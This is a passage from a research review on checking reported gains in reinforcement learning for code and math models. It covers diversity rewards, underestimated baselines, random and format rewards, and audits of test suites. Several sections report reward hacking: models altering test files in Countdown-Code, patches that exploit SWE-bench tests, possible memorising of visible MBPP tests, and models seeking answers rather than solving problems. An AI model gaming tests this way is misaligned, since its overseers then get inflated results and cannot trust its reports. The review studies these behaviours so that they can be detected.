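A diversity reward should raise pass@10 and pass@100, since a varied sample is more likely to contain a success. The reason it would also raise pass@1 is less obvious. The correctness-only policy solved about 87% of MBPP problems within a hundred attempts. Even if it solved all of those on every attempt, its pass@1 would be about 87%, below the 93.2% of the policy trained for diversity. So part of the gain must come from problems that the correctness-only policy almost never solves.

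Exploration could explain Le Bronnec and colleagues' results. If all 32 programs for a training problem take the same wrong approach, the test reward gives no signal. A diversity reward pushes some of them towards other approaches, and once one passes, the test reward reinforces it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found higher pass@1 and pass@k after rewarding diversity in meaning, and attributed the gains to exploration.

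The gain depended on the type of diversity reward. Rewarding programs for having few words in common, after removing comments and docstrings, raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on MBPP from 75.1 to 86.5. A reward based on code embeddings reached only 76.3. The paper describes the runs in this comparison as shorter than its main runs, but it gives the same figures for the JPlag reward in both places, so the JPlag policy may have trained for longer than the others.

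MBPP's tests allow a less favourable explanation. Each problem has three tests, and the dataset's creators checked only some of the problems by hand, according to its description on Hugging Face. The usual prompt also shows the model the tests. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, follows the task description with an instruction to pass the listed tests. *CHORD* (2026) also includes the tests in its prompt and treats them as part of the specification.

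The prompt in *Beyond pass@k* opens with the same sentence as EvalScope's and then inserts the problem's content. The paper does not specify whether that content includes the tests, but its examples suggest it does. Three programs for one problem all define a function `is_subset_sum` with three arguments, although the problem's description gives neither the name nor the number of arguments. Without these details most programs would fail, as Fetanat found when prompts left out function names.

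If the tests are visible, a policy could write a program that recognises the three test inputs and returns the expected answers. This trick would also work on new problems, because everything it needs is in the prompt. It could earn a diversity reward too, since a policy can store three answers in many ways without failing the tests. The diversity reward could help the policy discover the trick by making unusual programs more common, and the test reward would then reinforce it.

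Several results are consistent with this. The gains are largest on MBPP and small on TACO, which has hidden tests. The pass@100 of 99.3% leaves only three or four of the 500 problems unsolved, which is surprisingly few for a benchmark with imperfect tests. The five runs on MBPP also varied widely, as they might if the model learned a shortcut in only some runs.

But each of these results also has an explanation that doesn't involve exploiting the tests. MBPP is easier than the competition benchmarks, so exploration may succeed more often there. Visible tests also help a policy that is trying to solve the problem, because they clarify vague descriptions. PKPO reached a pass@100 of 99.0% with Qwen3-8B without any diversity reward, and runs can vary for many reasons. The programs printed in the paper are ordinary attempts to solve the problem, with no stored answers. Nothing in the study shows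 that a policy exploited the tests.

Running the saved programs on tests that the policy never saw would decide between the two explanations. MBPP+ has additional tests for many of the same problems. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used this design with MBPP+ and HumanEval+. It showed a model the original tests, held back the extended ones, and found that about 10% of solutions were defective. If both of the Qwen3-4B policies lost a tenth of their passing programs, their scores would fall to about 65% and 84%, and most of the gain would remain. If the policy trained for diversity also fell to about 65%, its gain would have come from fitting the visible tests. Searching the programs for the literal test inputs would be a quick preliminary check.

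MBPP+ has its own faults. Its creators removed 21 broken tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) excluded 28 more because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly through an error in how the extended tests compare large numbers. Another 29 had solutions that passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Both policies should therefore be tested on the same cleaned set of problems, and someone should read a sample of the new failures, because a reasonable program can fail when the task description is vague.

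The choice of checkpoint could explain a smaller part of the gain in pass@1. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best pass@10 on validation problems. Training on correctness alone makes programs more alike, so the correctness-only policy's pass@10 may peak while its pass@1 is still rising. Choosing each method's checkpoint by pass@1 would show whether this put that policy at a disadvantage. Re-scoring both sets of completions with a lenient extractor would check for a difference in markup, although training with the same extractor gave both policies the same incentive to learn its format.

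## Independent re-evaluations of reported gains

The MBPP gain from the diversity reward still needs an outside check with tests the policy never saw. Researchers have independently checked other published gains by measuring the starting model again, using stricter tests, or giving a simpler method the same amount of compute. Much of this work concerns mathematics, where the best-documented errors are in the baseline.

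### Starting models measured too low

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Several reported large gains from unlikely sources, such as random rewards, a single training example or the model's own confidence. The three researchers compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the one reported by the model's developer or a standardised evaluation. In most of the papers, the untrained model's score was much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the correctly measured untrained one.

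One of the seven was by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their starting score was about 49%, while a standardised evaluation had measured 64.3% for the same model. The table adds each reported gain to 49% and compares the result with the higher baseline:

| Reward used in training | Reported gain (points) | Implied final score | Difference from 64.3% |
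|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.1% | +13.8 |
| Majority vote among the model's own answers | 27.1 | 76.1% | +11.8 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 | 73.1% | +8.8 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.4% | +6.1 |
| Format only | 13.8 | 62.8% | −1.5 |

Against the higher baseline, the gain from rewarding correct answers halves and the gain from the format reward disappears. Chandak and colleagues suggest several causes of low baselines, including the wrong answer format, a weak answer parser, an unsuitable sampling temperature, a different token limit and a prompt without worked examples. A developer can fix all of these without training. If training mainly teaches the policy to compensate for a poor evaluation set-up, a better prompt would produce the same gain.

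The last column is only a rough guide, because its two scores come from different set-ups. A better set-up might also have raised the trained model's score, in which case the original gain would partly survive. Some of the developers' figures come from prompts with worked examples, while the papers used none. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt change that requires no training. Finding out how much of the gain survives requires running both models in the same good set-up, so they ask researchers to release trained models and individual outputs.

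### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Even against a baseline of 64.3%, the model trained on random rewards seems to have improved by about six points. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement needs another explanation.

In the published version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to GRPO's cap on update size. The cap typically stops an update from pushing a token's probability above 1.2 times or below 0.8 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, but the lower limit stops its fall at 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.05, both limits apply, at 0.06 and 0.04. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the cap blocks some of the downward pushes on likely tokens and none of the upward ones,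 so whatever the model already tends to write becomes more common.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is reasoning in the style of code, which helps it with mathematics. Under random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions that are equally good on average. GRPO shifted the policy towards whichever action it was already more likely to choose at the start, while a standard policy-gradient method did not.

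Other researchers dispute that the cap explains the mathematics scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, describes two rival explanations. One is contamination, in which the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this explanation by hypothesizing that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

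The other rival explanation is that strong models improve under random rewards regardless of their family, and that the bias from the cap is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that capped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. Its training problems came from sources not listed in Qwen2.5-Math's training data, which removes one route for contamination. Test sets such as MATH-500 could still be contaminated, and the paper acknowledges that others have found contamination there.

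*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. In one experiment, the training prompts contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of the problem, and the rewards were also random. An OLMo-2 model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% within 500 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Results differed sharply without the instruction. The training prompts contained no problems to memorise, so training must have strengthened something the model could already do. Part of that may be formatting, since the instruction also specified how to mark the final answer.

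These explanations can all be partly right. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link the conflicting results to how well each model already suits the task. The practical lesson is to train a control when measuring a gain. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points and rewards based on correct answers produced 29.1, so only the 7.7-point difference depends on the information in the reward.

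### How much of a gain is format learning

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, separated format from correctness more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with three alternative rewards. The first gave 1 for a correct answer. The second gave 1 for an answer in the right format, including a final expression that a mathematics library could parse, whether or not the answer was correct. The third added a length term to the format reward. This term rose with response length up to half the maximum and then fell, and it could not raise the reward for a badly formatted response.

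The first 15 steps of training produced more than 85% of the total improvement. During those steps the format reward did as well as the correctness reward, and responses became much shorter. After that, the model trained on format alone stopped improving. The table gives final scores from training on one of their two datasets, with one answer per problem:

| Reward used in training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
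|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.7 | 50.8 | 42.2 | 36.6 |
| Correct answers | 26.7 | 74.6 | 57.8 | 53.0 |
| Format | 26.7 | 72.6 | 55.4 | 51.6 |
| Format and length | 33.3 | 76.8 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

Training with the format reward raised the score by 15.0 points, compared with 16.4 points for the correctness reward. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 94.0% of MATH-500, and the model trained with the correctness reward solved 94.4%. The base model could therefore already find almost all of these solutions, and training made it produce them more reliably and in a form that the grader accepted.

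Xin and colleagues measured 50.8% for the base model on MATH-500, below the standardised figure of 64.3%. The format reward's gain on that benchmark falls from 21.8 points to 8.3 if the higher figure is used as the baseline.

The apparent advantage of the length term is less certain. More than half of its 3.8-point lead over the correctness reward comes from AIME 2024, where a 6.6-point difference is two problems out of 30. On hard problems, the model also sometimes repeated phrases and kept switching between lines of reasoning, which Xin and colleagues see as possibly exploiting the length reward.

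None of these studies trained a model to write programs, so their percentages do not transfer to code. Code has the same underlying problem, though, because changing the extractor alone can more than double a model's score. DiffuCoder's large gain on HumanEval from a reward for extractable code also resembles the early format learning in these studies. Format offers much less to gain when the starting policy already writes a proper code block almost every time. A program also has to meet many more conditions than a boxed number, so poor formatting is less likely to be the only reason it fails.

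A study of code could easily adopt the same two controls. One run would use random rewards and another a format reward, each with the same prompts, number of steps and optimiser as the main run. Suppose the pass rate rises from 40% to 55% with rewards based on test results, to 48% with the format reward and to 43% with random rewards. Then a reward that doesn't use test results can produce 8 of the 15 points. The starting policy should also get a well-chosen prompt and a lenient extractor, or the 40% may be too low.

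### Training on one grader and measuring with another

A better baseline cannot reveal whether a policy has learned to satisfy faulty tests, so researchers use two graders. They train the policy with an ordinary grader and measure the result with a stricter one that never affects the reward.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where the strict grader is exact. The model receives a Countdown puzzle in two files, one with the numbers and target and one with the test. It can solve the puzzle or alter the files so that the test passes anyway. The training reward combines the test result with a basic format term. The strict grader checks the model's expression against the original puzzle, and the researchers count a hack whenever the test passes but this check fails.

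Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. The others got better at the puzzles even though the loophole was open. The researchers then tried fine-tuning models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as is standard, but about 1.2% of these were hacks. The models still hardly ever hacked after fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to during reinforcement learning and hacked 96.3% of the time in the final evaluation. At most 3.7% of its outputs were real solutions, though its training reward looked close to perfect.

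The result varied by model, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked even after the same fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues also found that, in a fixed set of 2,000 examples, hacking began earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples were hacks than when 5% were. The filter had let the hacks through because it used the same faulty test as the reward, so a separate grader is useful for selecting training data as well as for measuring the finished policy.

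Real programming tasks have no exact grader, so evaluators usually use a larger set of hidden tests instead. Khalifa and colleagues used a version of this to test whether the behaviour carried over to HumanEval. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A language model then compared each program with both sets of tests and flagged programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. The behaviour did carry over, but this measurement depends on a model's judgement, whereas the puzzle had an exact check.

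A larger test suite can change scores considerably. Kadam cites the work behind HumanEval+, in which extra tests lowered pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9% and changed the ranking of models. Test suites don't detect padding, so length still needs to be measured separately.

### Auditing the tests themselves

Rajan's audit of programming tasks (June 2026, since revised) counted an attacking model's patch as an exploit only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the reference fix.

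The check had two stages. The first compared the text of the two patches, ignoring spacing and comments. For patches that still differed, a model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran this program twice with the reference fix, to discard inputs with unstable results, and once with the suspect patch. The share of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a confirmed exploit depended heavily on the attacker:

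| Attacking model | Any difference from the reference fix | Difference on a case the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The second column is the better guide to real errors, since some of the other differences may be harmless. The third row is closer to training, where the policy never sees the reference. In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks built for training, 2 to 4 of 16 usable tasks had an exploit. Two tasks are uncertain because every passing patch, by its own description, did what the reference does, and Rajan had not stored enough of the code to check this.

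The first version of the audit reported 28.6% for SWE-bench Verified. On three of those 14 tasks, the supposed exploits were actually the reference fix, since repairing a small bug is often the shortest way to pass the tests. This happened even more often with an attacker that could not see the reference, where 31% of passing patches matched the correct fix.

Automated repair of the tests went worse. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. A policy trained on those tests would lose reward for correct answers. An LLM judge then assessed whether new tests blocked their exploits. Execution could check 61 of its positive verdicts, and 30 were wrong. In one configuration, the judge marked 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Rajan's own software also had faults, including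 a script that applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and ran the tests anyway.

Finding a loophole does not show how often models use it. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. However, Sonnet 5.5 could exploit nearly every task whose tests it could pass at all, so most of the gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass rather than widespread exploitation. The gap that remained after accounting for this was modest.

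Rajan's checks of patches that had already passed give a more direct estimate. SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on recorded attempts that had passed their tests. Of 873 such attempts, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case the task described. A model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, and other reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, 9 of 112 tasks had an exploit, but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from leading models, or 0.9%. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, but it used different models, different attempts and a different rule for rejecting patches, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

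The harm that loose tests do to training is also uncertain. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment in which GRPO training on MBPP with leaky tests and with better ones produced held-out test scores only 0.20 points apart. The audit covers two of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified, and models from one family wrote the attacks, the probes and most of the reviews. Its firmest result is about method, because conclusions that a language model had reached by reading the code were repeatedly overturned when the code was run.

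### Equal compute and measures outside the reward

A gain can pass every test and still require more computation than it is worth. Many methods for improving code call the model several times to criticise and revise a program, but their developers compare them with a single attempt. A fairer baseline is best-of-n sampling, which draws n independent programs and keeps the one that scores best on some check.

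In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving code quality. Only 70 of them, or 11%, measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Of the 124 studies that trained a model, 15 did so. The remaining studies don't show whether a gain in security, for example, made the code slower or harder to read.

The re-evaluation gave ten techniques the same number of model calls. Its best-of-n baseline discarded programs that failed the public examples and then picked the one with the fewest weighted findings from code analysers. One of the techniques used GRPO, with a reward for passing tests without any analyser findings. These are some of the results for Gemma 4 31B, with four calls per task in every row except the first:

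| Method | Analyser issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's score (1–5) | HumanEval+ | New contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Self-criticism and revision | 24.6 | 4.21 | 85.0% | 26.2% |
| Repeated analyser feedback | 10.2 | 3.94 | 86.1% | 28.5% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, then best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |

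Self-criticism looks useful compared with a single attempt but poor compared with four independent attempts. Analyser feedback removed the most issues, but the judge rated the resulting code below the best of four attempts on all four models in the study. Reinforcement learning also reduced the issues that its reward counted. The judge's ratings showed no clear improvement for the larger of the two trained models, although they did for the smaller Gemma model. Human raters scored the trained models' code only 0.07 points higher when results for both were pooled, well within the margin of error of about 0.26.

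Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Judging by point estimates, 51 improved everything they targeted compared with a single attempt. Compared with best-of-n sampling, only one was better on its main target by more than the 95% interval, while 22 were worse and 43 showed no clear difference. If all 66 were only as good as best-of-n sampling, about two would appear better by chance (66 × 2.5% = 1.65), so the one success is weak evidence that the technique works better.

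This comparison needs some care for trained policies because the baseline used about four calls per task, while nearly all of the trained models used one. None of the ten training techniques beat that baseline on every target, but three beat a baseline of two calls. A developer who will serve millions of requests may reasonably pay for training once to avoid paying for extra samples on every request. Kadam's budget leaves out the cost of training, so it doesn't show which option is cheaper.

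Methods in other areas also did worse on measures they did not optimise. Of 29 security techniques, 23 produced fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n sampling did, but only 6 produced more programs that were both working and secure. All 22 techniques for faster code reduced running time compared with a single attempt, but only 9 did better on a score based on processor instruction count, which varies much less between runs.

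Length can distort several of these measures. Tidy filler improves the rate of issues per 1,000 lines, as it does Pylint's score, without fixing anything. Kadam therefore also counted issues per program and used judges that adjust for length. The programs from best-of-four sampling were 2% to 13% shorter than single attempts, so padding does not explain their advantage. Kadam found no study of code that controlled for length when using a judge's readability score as the reward, and no study in the review measured how length bias affects code quality. Published gains in judged readability may therefore include some credit for longer programs.

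The re-evaluation has weaknesses too. It matched the number of calls rather than tokens, and a call that writes a critique may use far fewer or far more tokens than one that writes a program. The analysers that ranked the best-of-n samples also contributed to the issue counts, so Kadam gives more weight to the other measures. The maintainability scores cover wrong programs as well as right ones, so a method that produces short, broken code could score well. The comparison of 66 techniques used one medium-sized model and mostly short Python tasks, and 14 of the reimplementations had no published figure to check against. In the review, language models did the first screening and data extraction, and the full text was unavailable for 687 of the 1,777 reports that Kadam sought.

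### What seeds, intervals and fresh problems add

Small benchmarks make chance gains likely. On AIME's 30 problems, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and a score of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 17.5 points. Xin and colleagues' best AIME result was 40.0% with the format-and-length reward, against 26.7% with a reward based on correct answers. That is a difference of four problems, from one run of each. It is weak evidence that the first reward works better, and a confidence interval would have made this clear to readers.

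Intervals need a correction when a study makes many comparisons. Kadam made 1,272 comparisons with best-of-n sampling. If no technique had any effect, about 64 of these would still look significant at the 5% level. Kadam found 536 that looked significant, and 494 remained so after a standard correction for false discoveries.

An interval calculated over problems doesn't account for random variation between training runs, as the repeated runs with the diversity reward showed, so a claim about a training method needs several complete runs with different seeds. Kadam's comparison ran every configuration three times, and the variation between runs was usually well below the margin of error from the choice of problems.

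Testing on problems published after the model's training data ends protects against contamination. HumanEval dates from 2021, and researchers have found substantial overlap between popular code benchmarks and public training data. In Kadam's comparison of 66 techniques, 58 scored below a single attempt on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ combined, but 57 scored above it on programming contests held after July 1, 2026.

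Contamination is one possible reason for the losses on HumanEval+. If a model has memorised a solution, a technique that makes it write something different can only lower its score. The other possible reason is a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 96% has far more room to fall than to rise. Results on the new contests can't show which is right, because no model scores near the top on them. They are also less precise, with margins of error of about 6 points, compared with 1.4 to 4.6 on HumanEval+. But seven of the techniques tested on Gemma 4 31B lost 7.7 to 11.1 points on HumanEval+, and losses of that size would have been visible on the contests too.

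Using new problems does not fix a weak grader or a leaky test environment. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models unseen programming problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. If the answers had been accessible, a benchmark would have counted successful attempts as solved problems, even though the problems were new.
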